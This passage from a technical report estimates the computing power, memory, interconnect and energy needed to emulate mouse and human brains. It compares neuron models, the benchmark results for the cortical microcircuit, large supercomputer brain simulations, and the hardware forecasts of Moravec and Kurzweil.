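Zanichelli and colleagues made a new estimate for two scenarios by counting the operations in each model's equations and multiplying by the number of neurons and synapses in a worm, a fly, a mouse and a human. The simpler scenario has integrate-and-fire neurons whose synapses respond to each spike with a current that rises and decays. The more complex one has Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments, and synapses that weaken or strengthen for a short time after use.

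The estimates for the mouse are 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, or about 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes for its 70 million neurons. One recent GPU can do that much arithmetic but has less than a third of the memory. The FLOP/s estimates are too low to cover updating thousands of synapses per neuron at every step, so they are presumably based on event-driven synapses.

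If the same figures held for human cortical neurons, one microcircuit would need 2.4 × 10^10 to 3.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s and 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of memory. A cortex of 16 billion neurons would need at most 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which 46 H100s could supply, but holding it in memory would take 3,000 to 6,000 H100s (own arithmetic). For a whole human brain with every synapse updated at every step, Zanichelli and colleagues expect the complex scenario to need a cluster about as capable as xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s when they described it.

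For one microcircuit with ion channels, the roadmap's computing estimate is nearly 10,000 times the 2025 report's upper estimate. Most of the difference comes from the number of compartments: the roadmap, scaled down to one microcircuit, assumes one per synapse, or 3,750 per neuron, while the 2025 report assumes five per neuron. The roadmap also allows about 12 times as much computing per compartment (own arithmetic). The computing needed for a model with ion channels therefore depends heavily on how finely the model divides the dendrites.

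Neither scenario is an upper limit, because both leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. They also exclude lasting changes in synaptic strength, so the emulation could not form new memories. That is a large omission for a human-level AI. eBrain II's 192 bits per stored entry suggest how much storage learning can add.

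The 2025 report also repeats a storage range from the roadmap whose upper end, 1.12 × 10^28 bits, appears to be a mistake. The roadmap derives this figure from 10^11 neurons with 10,000 compartments each and 14 bytes per compartment, which gives 1.12 × 10^17 bits (own arithmetic). The printed number is exactly 10^11 times larger, as though someone had multiplied by the number of neurons twice.

### A deep network that imitates one neuron

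In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem measured how complicated a neuron is by training artificial networks to reproduce the output of a simulated pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The simulation includes the cell's branching shape and 12 kinds of ion channel in each dendritic compartment.

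They fed the simulated cell random spikes across all its dendrites and recorded its voltage and output spikes. They gave a network the same input and had it predict, for each millisecond, the voltage and whether the cell fired. They first tried this on an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit was enough.

The pyramidal cell was much harder to imitate. Fully connected networks failed, and a good fit required a convolutional network, which looks for patterns over time, with seven layers of 128 channels each. It explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it rated the first as more likely to contain a spike 99.1% of the time. Even so, because most milliseconds contain no spike, a false alarm rate of only 0.2% would add two spurious spikes a second (own arithmetic), about as many as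 a quiet neuron fires.

Beniaguev and colleagues (*Neuron*, 2021) then removed the NMDA receptor. This receptor passes current only if the surrounding membrane is already excited, so neighbouring synapses amplify one another, and its current lasts tens of milliseconds. Without it, one hidden layer of 128 units fitted the cell just as well. The network therefore needed most of its depth to reproduce this one mechanism, although the simplified cell was still too complex for the one-unit network. ELSC's *Paper of the month* (2021), a summary from the researchers' own institute, gives five to eight layers for the full cell and, like the paper, one layer for the cell without the receptors.

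This result supports Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, because a neuron that takes a seven-layer network to reproduce does far more than add up its inputs. But it also supports the other side. The network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation it copied, which shows that much of the biophysical detail can be left out with little effect on the spikes.

Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound. Training may have missed a smaller network that works equally well, and they tried only two types of network. They also required the network to reproduce each spike to the millisecond in response to random input, which is more than most tasks are likely to need. The network copied a model of a neuron rather than a living one, so the measurement leaves out any mechanism the model lacks.

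In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2024), Aaron Spieler and colleagues later matched the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, where the convolutional networks had millions. They gave their model slowly decaying memory units and grouped its inputs into branches, as a dendrite does. If each parameter takes two operations per millisecond, a neuron needs 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s instead of the 10^10 that Carlsmith's figure of 10^21 implies. A cortex of 16 billion such neurons would need about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or some 230 H100s (own arithmetic). This greatly weakens the case for 10^21, at least where it rests on the imitation experiment.

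GPUs are also well suited to the extra computing, because a complex neuron would add a lot of arithmetic but little memory traffic. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that learning would change only the first layer of their network, where the synapses are. Neurons of the same type could then share the deeper layers if their shapes were similar enough, and the chip could fetch the shared weights once for thousands of neurons.

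Dendrites may also be simpler than the seven layers suggest. Four hidden units were enough to reproduce a single branch with nine synapses and NMDA receptors. One of the units responded when the synapses fired in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. ELSC describes the branch as matching its input against a set of templates in space and time. The neurons that Venkatachalam and colleagues designed have segments that similarly each recognise a pattern, but nobody has shown that those segments capture as much as the four hidden units do.

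### Whether the column is a unit

An engineer can simplify further by replacing groups of neurons, if the groups work as units, as Mountcastle and Hawkins think they do. Di Giorgio, who draws on the work of Hawkins's company Numenta, acknowledges that regions differ in their layers and types of neuron but calls the cortex "remarkably homogeneous" in how its cells and areas behave.

Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams argued the opposite in *The cortical column: a structure without a function* (2005). Their main example was the ocular dominance column, a strip of visual cortex whose cells prefer one eye. Only some species have these columns, and they vary greatly even between members of one species, yet no visual ability seems to depend on them. Horton and Adams concluded that the column had failed as a unifying principle and that researchers would have to describe each area's circuits separately.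 Their evidence against ocular dominance columns is strong, but it doesn't rule out a common circuit without visible borders, which is closer to what Hawkins has in mind.

Newer recordings give some reason to doubt that all the cells in a column do the same job. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 study of 685 neurons in a speech area of the human cortex, in which neurons at different depths responded to different features of speech. Mountcastle had found nearly the same response at every depth. The two findings are compatible if cells in a column share a location or a general topic but differ in detail. Those differences matter for eBrain II because its design treats each minicolumn as a single unit.

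The number of cells also varies. A cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex contained about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, while a sample of human temporal cortex of about the same volume had roughly 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses. If the human cortex there is 2.5 mm thick, one square millimetre of its surface covers about 38,000 neurons and 360 million synapses (own arithmetic). Hawkins assumes 100,000 neurons and 500 million synapses. The human sample came from one patient's epilepsy surgery and software did most of the counting, so it can't establish the average for a whole cortex.

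Such differences change a total by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the differences between levels of detail. An estimate based on the area and power each synapse needs doesn't depend on columns, so it would still hold if Horton and Adams were entirely right. However, the savings from treating a minicolumn as one unit, or from replacing each column with a small trained network, might disappear. Engineers would also have to work out many different circuits instead of one, which would make the software harder to write but wouldn't require bigger chips.

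### What a cortex-only total leaves out

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 69 billion neurons, compared with the cortex's 16 billion. All other regions together have fewer than 1 billion. They include the thalamus, which passes signals from the eyes and ears to the cortex; the basal ganglia, which help select actions; and the hippocampus, which is needed to form new memories of events.

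Adding the thalamus, basal ganglia and hippocampus would therefore increase the number of neurons by at most about 6% (own arithmetic). Leaving them out would save little hardware and may remove abilities that a human-level AI needs. For instance, a cortex without a hippocampus might know a great deal but be unable to remember a conversation from the day before. Builders would have to either emulate these regions, whose circuits differ from the cortex's, or find programs that perform the same functions.

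How much hardware the cerebellum adds depends on whether the requirement scales with synapses or neurons. A human-scale cerebellum model built by the neuroscientist Tadashi Yamazaki's group had 68 billion neurons but only 5.4 trillion synapses, about 80 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues put the neocortex at 164 trillion synapses. Adding a cerebellum to a cortex would therefore take about 3% more hardware if the requirement scales with synapses, as it does for memory, but more than 400% more if it scales with neurons, as it does when each one runs a computationally demanding ion-channel model (own arithmetic). Most of the cerebellum's neurons are tiny granule cells with only a few inputs, though, so a sensible designer would use a much simpler model for them than for pyramidal cells.

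An emulated brain also needs a body and an environment. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a detailed body would take about 100 trillion FLOP/s and a convincing environment several hundred trillion. A single H100 could do the arithmetic for both (own calculation), and simpler versions would be enough for most purposes.

### An experiment that would narrow the range

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed building a reference model at the highest possible resolution, then simplifying it until the results changed noticeably. A single column would be a good place to try this. Researchers could train a detailed column model on a task, such as recognising a sequence of sounds, then replace its neurons with five-compartment neurons, then with integrate-and-fire neurons, and finally with one unit per minicolumn, measuring how well each version performed the task.

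Researchers would need to test each simplified version both with and without retraining, because a version could easily fail without retraining and pass with it. The test without retraining shows whether the simple neurons reproduce the workings of the detailed column, as an emulation requires. Retraining the version first shows whether a column of simple neurons can learn to do the same job by any method, which is what matters for human-level AI.

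Existing hardware is enough for this. At the roadmap's figure for ion channels, about two H100s could simulate one column in real time, and about 800 could simulate a year of biological time in a day (own arithmetic). Training by gradient descent, the standard method for deep networks, would take several times more computation. Choosing the task is harder. If it is too easy, every version will look adequate, and a simplified column might match the detailed one on familiar inputs but fail on new ones. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up.

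Whole-brain models of the fruit fly, built from its wiring diagram, have predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming work. This suggests that wiring accounts for a good deal of behaviour, at least in insects. For the larval zebrafish, a benchmark called ZAPBench tests how well models predict 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons from the previous 10 seconds. But its recordings have only one sample a second, so they can't show whether a model gets the timing of individual spikes right.

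The column experiment would be more informative if integrate-and-fire neurons did as well as the detailed ones on hard tasks than if they did worse. If they did as well, the higher estimates would lose most of their relevance to human-level AI, although a copy of a particular person's brain might still need the detail. Worse performance could mean that the detail is essential, or just that the researchers trained the simple version badly.

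## Memory, wiring and the measured energy of column simulations

Two H100s are enough for a column with ion channels only if arithmetic sets the limit. In practice it rarely does, because processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing power. Measurements published between 2018 and 2026 on one standard model can be used to quantify these bottlenecks.

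### The standard test

The model is the cortical microcircuit that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It has 77,169 integrate-and-fire neurons in four layers, each with an excitatory and an inhibitory population. Neurons are connected at random, with probabilities for each pair of populations taken from experiments on rats and cats. An average neuron has 3,880 outgoing synapses and fires 3.2 times a second. A constant current or random spikes replace input from the rest of the brain.

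The network performs no task. It produces irregular, unsynchronised activity. A simulator passes the test if its firing rates, the irregularity of its spike intervals and the correlations between its neurons match reference data.

*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes how the microcircuit model became a benchmark. Earlier models were scaled-down versions of the cortex, and nobody could be sure how much the scaling had changed their activity. The microcircuit removed that doubt by including all the neurons and local synapses under a square millimetre of cortical surface. It is also hard to simulate for its size, because larger networks are less densely connected. When it appeared, computers needed several minutes to simulate one second of biological time, which left plenty of room to compete on speed. From 2015, anyone could download it with the simulation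 program NEST.

However, the test checks little about what the synapses store. The statistics stay the same if a program replaces all the weights in a population with their average. A program can also regenerate the random connections from a seed instead of storing them. A machine that takes these shortcuts can pass the test, but it could not store what a network had learned, because learned weights are neither equal nor random. Senk and colleagues therefore want researchers to declare such limitations.

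### From 9,900 nanojoules per event to 13

Ten seconds of the model's activity contain about 9.6 billion synaptic events. The table lists results that Senk and colleagues collected up to 2023, followed by two from *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026). The speeds are converted from the published real-time factors, and 2 means twice as fast as biology.

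| Year | Hardware | Speed | Energy per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 servers with Intel CPUs | 0.41 | 9,900 nJ |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 0.05 | 4,400 nJ |
| 2018 | one GPU (Tesla V100) | 0.54 | 470 nJ |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, improved software | 1.0 | 600 nJ |
| 2021 | one GPU (RTX 2080 Ti) | 0.95 | 250 nJ |
| 2022 | one server with AMD CPUs | 1.5 | 330 nJ |
| 2022 | IBM cluster of several hundred FPGAs | 4.0 | 284 nJ |
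| 2023 | one GPU (RTX 4090) | 3.7 | 74 nJ |
| 2023 | 35 FPGAs (neuroAIx) | 20 | 48 nJ |
| 2024 | one FPGA (Agilex 7) | 1.3 | 21 nJ |
| 2026 | four Graphcore IPUs | 22.7 | 13 nJ |

The two SpiNNaker results come from the same kind of chip. It was designed for time steps of 1 millisecond, but the microcircuit needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and in 2018 the chip had to run the simulation 20 times slower than real time. A year later, dividing the synaptic work better among its cores brought it up to real time and cut the energy per event to about a seventh. For CPUs and GPUs, though, Senk and colleagues find that speed has mostly followed the number of transistors that fit on a chip. If that trend continues, they think even ten times real-time speed will be hard to reach without much better algorithms.

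The IPU is a machine-learning chip from the British company Graphcore. Its result is the fastest in the table, but its energy figure covers only the four chips. The neuroAIx figure also includes external memory and other parts on the circuit boards. Counting only the FPGA's programmable logic lowers the 2024 result from 21 to 9 nanojoules. *NeuroRing* (Al Hafiz and Podobas, 2026) cites 783 nanojoules for the IBM cluster instead of 284. Differences of less than a factor of three between machines are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

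The analogue BrainScaleS wafer has reached 12 nanojoules per event, but only on a scaled-down version of the model, so analogue hardware has no clear lead yet on this test. The brain uses an estimated 19 to 760 femtojoules per event, at least 17,000 times less than the IPUs (own arithmetic).

### One row of the table, scaled up to a cortex

The IPU result can be scaled up in three steps (own arithmetic, like the other totals in this part):

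- 150,000 square millimetres of cortex, with one microcircuit each, make 150,000 microcircuits
- 150,000 × 960 million events per second = 1.44 × 10^14 events per second
- 1.44 × 10^14 events per second × 13 nanojoules = 1.9 megawatts

The same steps give 11 megawatts for the RTX 4090, and the AMD server led to 45.

The estimate of 1.9 megawatts leaves out any energy the chips use while idle. Four IPUs draw about 290 watts when they run the microcircuit at full speed, and a cortex would need 600,000 IPUs. Together they would draw 43 megawatts and run the cortex 22.7 times faster than biology. Running it in real time would take just as many chips, because a microcircuit needs at least four and leaves no room for a second one to share them in turns. The chips would then be idle about 96% of the time, and if an idle chip drew a tenth of its working power, idling would add 4 megawatts.

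The scaled-up cortex would also lack more than half of its synapses, mostly long-distance ones, if 10,000 per neuron is realistic, as Kurth and colleagues say. If the missing synapses received spikes as often as the others, adding them would raise the power from 1.9 to 4.9 megawatts and the number of chips to about 1.5 million. All the synapses are fixed, so none of these figures include learning.

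### What the connections between distant areas cost

Restoring the missing synapses also means carrying spikes to them. The 12 billion neurons in this cortex together fire about 37 billion times a second, and each spike must reach roughly 6,000 synapses elsewhere. The energy this takes depends on how many chips hold those synapses, because one message can serve all the synapses on the same chip.

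Figures from Indiveri and colleagues imply that sending a spike across one link between chips takes 4 to 8 nanojoules. If each message crosses 10 links and a neuron's distant synapses are on 10 chips, the messages take 15 to 30 kilowatts, which adds little to the power for synaptic events. If every distant synapse is instead on a different chip, the messages take 9 to 18 megawatts, several times the power for synaptic events (own arithmetic). Placing connected neurons near each other could therefore save more power than any improvement in the synapse circuits.

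Sending many small messages also uses network links inefficiently. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated a network the size of the human brain on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine, using 294,912 parallel processes. Each process sent spikes to about 19,000 others on average. The average message was 357 bytes, but network links reach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes, so messages sent separately would have used about 4% of a link's capacity.

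Feng and colleagues bundle messages that share the next stop on their route, then unpack and regroup them there. They also use the time a spike takes to travel along an axon. This delay averages 76 time steps in their model, so the computer can send most spikes while it calculates the steps in between. The brain's long connections are slow, which gives a machine more time to deliver their spikes. Together, these methods made the whole simulation 59 to 262% faster than standard communication routines did, depending on the number of processors.

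How much distance matters also depends on how fast the simulation must run. Neuroscientists would like to run the microcircuit 100 times faster than biology to study learning over days or weeks. Each 0.1-millisecond step would then have to finish in 1 microsecond. A message takes about 0.5 microseconds to cross a modern supercomputer network and 5 to cross an older one, so communication alone would take at least half the step. A human-level AI that thinks at human speed has 100 microseconds for the same step, so the delay matters far less.

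A model of monkey cortex suggests how much long connections slow a simulation. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, simulated 32 connected areas of macaque visual cortex, each represented by a patch of one square millimetre and run on its own V100 GPU. The model ran about 15 times slower than real time, whereas a single microcircuit had run 1.84 times slower than real time on a V100 in 2018. Each macaque area has about 2.5 times as many synapses as the microcircuit, which explains part of the difference but leaves a slowdown of about a factor of three (own arithmetic). Different software and higher neural activity may account for some of this, but Golosio and colleagues regard spike communication between computers as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons.

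### eBrain II's requirements on current accelerators

At full activity, the human-scale model for eBrain II needs 162 TFLOP/s of arithmetic, 50 terabytes of storage and 200 terabytes a second of memory traffic. Nvidia rates its B300 at about 75 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, with 288 gigabytes of memory, 8 terabytes a second of memory traffic and up to 1.4 kilowatts of power. The number of chips can be worked out separately for each requirement:

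- arithmetic: 162 ÷ 75 = 2.2, so 3 chips
- memory traffic: 200 ÷ 8 = 25 chips
- storage: 50,000 ÷ 288 = 173.6, so 174 chips

A machine has to meet all three, so it needs 174 chips, which would draw 244 kilowatts. This is 16 times the 15.3 kilowatts that Stathis and colleagues estimated for eBrain II at full activity, without counting host computers and cooling. Each chip would use less than 2% of its arithmetic capacity. The calculations in this part are this report's own.

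The LX2 processor in LineShine gives a similar result. The model would need 3 of them for the arithmetic, 50 for the memory traffic and 174 for the storage. But most of an LX2's memory is ordinary DRAM, which is slower than its 32 gigabytes of fast memory. Keeping the whole model in fast memory would take 1,563 processors.

Storage determines the number of chips, so storing fewer bytes per synapse saves hardware. The table repeats the calculation for three other cases. One case uses 22-bit numbers, the format planned for eBrain III. Another fixes the weights, so the model can drop its learning traces, keep only a 16-bit weight per entry, and skip updating a column of entries after each outgoing spike. The last row gives every biological synapse its own 7-byte entry, as Schöfmann and colleagues do, with 4 bytes for the weight, 1 for the delay and 2 for the target neuron. It assumes 16 billion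 integrate-and-fire neurons firing 3.2 times a second.

| Model | Bytes per entry | B300s for arithmetic | B300s for traffic | B300s for storage | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBrain II, learning | 24 | 3 | 25 | 174 | 244 kW |
| eBrain II, learning, 22-bit numbers | 16.5 | 3 | 18 | 120 | 168 kW |
| eBrain II, fixed weights | 2 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 20 kW |
| 100 trillion separate synapses, fixed | 7 | 13 | 280 | 2,431 | 3.4 MW |

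Storage remains the largest requirement in every row. Removing learning saves far more storage than using fewer bits per number, and two standard servers with eight GPUs each could then hold the whole eBrain II model. But a human-level AI would probably have to learn while it runs, so the first two rows are more relevant.

Existing programs also need more than 7 bytes per synapse. In their largest runs, Golosio and colleagues put 2.53 billion synapses on a GPU with 64 gigabytes of memory, or about 25 bytes per synapse. At that density, 100 trillion synapses would need about 8,700 B300s and 12 megawatts.

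Feng and colleagues avoid most of the storage for synapses by regenerating them each time a neuron fires. The program seeds a random-number generator with a value derived from the neuron's identity, so the generator produces the same targets, weights and delays every time. In a test on 144 nodes, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original. The method uses more computation to save memory, and these machines have plenty of computing capacity. But it works only for connections that follow a random rule and never change. A brain's knowledge lies in how its connections differ from such a rule, and those differences have to stay in memory.

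### Why spikes use a GPU so poorly

The calculation above assumes that the memory runs at its rated speed, but simulations of the microcircuit fall far short of such ratings. Running at 3.7 times real-time speed, the RTX 4090 handled about 3.5 billion synaptic events a second. At 7 bytes per synapse, reading them takes 25 gigabytes a second, or 2.5% of the card's memory bandwidth, and the arithmetic uses well under 0.1% of the card's rated computing speed (own arithmetic).

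One reason is that the memory accesses are scattered. When a neuron fires, the program looks up its list of about 3,880 synapses. The list can be stored contiguously, which lets a GPU read it efficiently, but the target neurons could be anywhere in the network. For each synapse, the program adds the weight to a number stored at a location that depends on the target and the delay. Memory delivers data in blocks, so most of each block is wasted if the program needs only one number from it.

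CPUs have the same problem. Kurth and colleagues spread up to 128 program threads over their server so that as few as possible shared a cache, the small, fast memory next to the processor cores. The simulation sped up steadily as they added threads, then suddenly slowed down at the 33rd, the first that had to share a cache. With 64 threads, 25% of cache accesses failed to find their data when the threads were spread out and 43% when they were packed together. Thread placement wouldn't matter this much if arithmetic limited the simulation's speed.

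Simulations of spiking networks also rarely reuse data soon after fetching it. At 3.2 spikes a second, a neuron's weights are needed only about every 0.3 seconds, or 3,000 steps (own arithmetic), and other data replaces them in the cache long before then.

A single step also contains very little work to share among thousands of processors. About 25 neurons of the microcircuit fire in each 0.1 milliseconds and cause some 96,000 synaptic events, or 2.7 for each of the 35,328 threads on four IPUs. The threads have to wait for one another at the end of each operation, and Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the busiest one has at least four times the average load. A GPU also has to start a new program several times per step. Each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds, according to Senk and colleagues, and the simulator GeNN needs four per step, which limits it to about ten times faster than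 real time even if everything else takes no time. These overheads matter because the microcircuit is small, and a larger network would use each GPU somewhat more efficiently.

The IPU avoids much of the overhead of scattered memory access. Each of its 1,472 cores has 624 kibibytes of its own memory and can reach any address in it within six clock cycles. Schöfmann and colleagues arrange the cores in a grid, so that each core stores only the synapses from one group of neurons to another. A group's spikes then travel as one short list to the cores that hold its synapses. Delivering the spikes still took the most time of any phase of the simulation, and updating the neurons took the least. Storing weights in 16 bits instead of 32 saved memory but no time, because the chip handles at least 32 bits at once. Doubling the number of chips from four to eight reduced the speed from 22.7 to at most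 15.6 times real time.

Memory fast enough for scattered access holds far less than slower memory. Unlike the IPU, NeuroRing, the design by Al Hafiz and Podobas, keeps the synapses in high-bandwidth DRAM next to two FPGAs, using 8 bytes per synapse. Before the simulation starts, it sorts each neuron's list of targets by distance, so that nearby targets receive spikes first. It runs the full microcircuit at 1.2 times real time, much more slowly than the IPUs but on half as many chips.

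If a B300 also achieved only 2.5% of its rated memory speed, memory traffic would require more chips than storage. The eBrain II model would need 1,000 chips and 1.4 megawatts, and a cortex with 100 trillion separate synapses would need about 11,000 chips and 16 megawatts (own arithmetic). The RTX 4090's energy per event gives 24 megawatts for the same cortex, which is reasonably close. The eBrain II model should achieve more than 2.5%, because an incoming spike reads a whole row of 2,400 bytes, so it probably needs between 174 and 1,000 chips. At either end of that range, memory determines how many chips and how much power are needed, and arithmetic hardly affects either.

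### The largest simulations so far

Several teams have simulated networks far larger than one microcircuit. In November 2025, the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced that it had simulated the whole mouse cortex with the Allen Institute and other partners on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses and ran on 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes. Each neuron had many compartments with their own voltages and ion flows, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds (blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works*, 2025).

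Fugaku as a whole draws roughly 30 megawatts, so simulating one second of mouse cortex activity took something like 900 megajoules. Scaled up by the number of neurons, a real-time simulation of a human cortex at the same level of detail would need about 1,600 gigawatts, nearly half of the world's average electricity output (own arithmetic). Newer chips and simpler neuron models could reduce this enormously, but the total still depends heavily on the level of detail.

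The mouse simulation reproduced a cortex at rest. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that it showed such simulations are technically feasible, and that simulations on the scale of a monkey brain were now within reach. He added that making them biologically realistic would take much more experimental data and model building.

The LineShine simulation is much larger but uses simpler neurons. Feng and colleagues report 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons, about 16 billion of them representing the cortex, and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes. The machine sustained 24.4 × 10^15 operations a second, about 1.1% of its rated maximum (own arithmetic), which fits the pattern on smaller machines. The main phase took around 2,900 seconds. Feng and colleagues don't report the power used or how much biological time this phase covered, and without the biological time the simulation's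 speed can't be compared with a brain's. The Digital Brain project reached the same number of neurons in 2024, with 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs, without storing the synapses individually.

In the network on LineShine, the connections between regions follow brain scans, but those between individual neurons are random and their weights never change. Feng and colleagues simulated resting activity in a healthy and an epileptic version. As evidence, they show the spikes of 5,638 neurons from the part of the cortex that handles touch. These neurons fire steadily in the healthy version, while their firing is more irregular and clustered in the epileptic one. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the output of such simulations doesn't yet match the signals in brain scans.

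Diesmann leads a project, described by Futurism, that plans to simulate a cortex of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a European supercomputer at Jülich in Germany. The evidence that the network will fit comes from Golosio and colleagues, who ran simulations on up to 1,024 GPUs of another supercomputer, Leonardo. Those simulations had about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses (own arithmetic). For larger sizes, they had four GPUs build their share of the network as if all the others were present. This is a sound way to estimate memory use and construction time, but it can't predict how fast the finished network will run because no spikes travel during the test.

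| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque visual areas | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | 15 times slower than real time | resting |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million, detailed | 26 billion | 145,728 Fugaku nodes | 32 times slower | resting |
| Human-scale brain | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 LineShine nodes | not reported | resting, healthy and epileptic |
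| Human-scale cortex | 20 billion | 100 trillion | JUPITER | planned | – |

None of the completed simulations in the table involves vision, movement or problem solving. They also do not include learning, and Senk and colleagues consider lasting changes in synapses out of reach for models larger than the microcircuit, even with the best current simulators. At 15 times slower than real time, a network would need 15 years to acquire a year of experience. Separately, Al Hafiz and Podobas used their FPGAs to run a network of 3,645 competing neurons that solves Sudoku, which they tested on three easy puzzles.

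## What adequate hardware would show about general intelligence

The network that Feng and colleagues simulated has as many neurons as a human brain, but it can't do anything a person would recognise as thinking. Even so, people have long argued that once the hardware is big enough, human-level AI must be possible now or soon. Written out, the argument goes like this:

- The human brain is a physical system with general intelligence, so a physical system can have it.
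- A computer with a certain speed and memory could do everything the brain does.
- Computers with that speed and memory exist.
- Therefore only the software is missing.

Many people add that the software will follow soon. That is a separate claim, and nothing in the list supports it.

Few AI researchers dispute that the brain's example is enough to show that a machine could be intelligent, though some philosophers do. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) mentions John Searle, who considers the idea of an intelligent non-biological machine incoherent. Searle's objection is mainly about whether a machine could understand anything, so it matters less if the goal is a machine that performs the same tasks as a person.

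The brain also depends on a design that evolution produced and on decades of learning. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) points out that the human genome has only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one. A few billion bits fit into a gigabyte, so the brain's starting design may be a fairly short program, though a short program can still be very hard to find.

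The computing power needed to match the brain depends on how much of the brain's detail matters. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations a second, one server would be enough, while the highest estimates call for a very large data centre. Machines of both sizes exist, so on arithmetic alone, the hardware is sufficient and the software is missing. But saying that "only" the software is missing understates how much remains to be done.

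John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, accepted the whole argument but did not use it to predict a date for human-level AI. In the 1970s he wrote that existing computers were sufficient but that the field needed some theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. In 2007 he still thought the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough, if people had known how to program them. But he wrote that most researchers believed new fundamental ideas were necessary, and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level AI would arrive.

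Decades without human-level AI don't refute McCarthy's claim, because it may be that nobody had found the right program. His claim also doesn't help predict how long finding it will take.

### The dates Moravec and Kurzweil gave

Hans Moravec, a roboticist and McCarthy's student, disagreed with him about the hardware. In the early 1970s he found that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recounts that his first estimate, based on comparing switching operations in the brain and in computers, was about 10^12 operations a second. That was a million times what his machines could do, and colleagues considered it horribly pessimistic.

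His later estimates started from the retina, which he compared with robot vision programs:

- 1 million edge and motion detections × 10 images a second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions a second
- 10^9 × 100,000, the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's = 10^14 instructions a second

In the 1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume and got 10^13. He changed the method because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. The change is reasonable, but it shows how easily the result can move by a factor of ten.

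Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because Moravec had no independent measurement of that fraction. McCarthy objected that chess programs substituted huge amounts of computation for understanding, so Deep Blue's speed doesn't show how much computation good chess requires.

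Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and technology writer, gave two estimates in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. For functional equivalence, he scaled up from programs that imitate parts of the hearing system and the cerebellum, got 10^14 to 10^15 calculations a second, and used 10^16 to be cautious. For a simulation with detailed neurons, he multiplied 10^16 synaptic transactions a second by 1,000 calculations each to get 10^19. The number of transactions looks much too high because it assumes that each of 10^14 connections is active about 200 times a second, while Carlsmith allows at most one spike a second. At one a second, the same method gives 10^17 (own arithmetic).

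*Long Live AI* (Kurzweil Library, 2005) predicted that 10^16 calculations a second would cost $1,000 by around 2020. It gave no separate date for 10^19, but said that an estimate 1,000 times too low would cause a delay of only about eight years, which implies about 2028.

The table compares the hardware forecasts with what happened. An asterisk marks figures calculated for this report. The comparisons are rough because instructions, calculations and low-precision operations are not equivalent.

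| Forecast | Operations per second | Expected hardware | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 | special machine within ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme | no such programme |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10^13 | $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 | a V100 at about that price reached 10^14 by 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | supercomputers within a decade, cheap machines in the 2020s | IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 10^14 by 2005, a gaming card 8.3 × 10^13 by January 2023 |
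| Kurzweil, functional equivalence | 10^16 | $1,000 computer by about 2020 | $1,000 bought about 10^13 in a V100* |
| Kurzweil, detailed neurons | 10^19 | $1,000 computer by about 2028* | about 7,000 H100s are enough, at a far higher price* |

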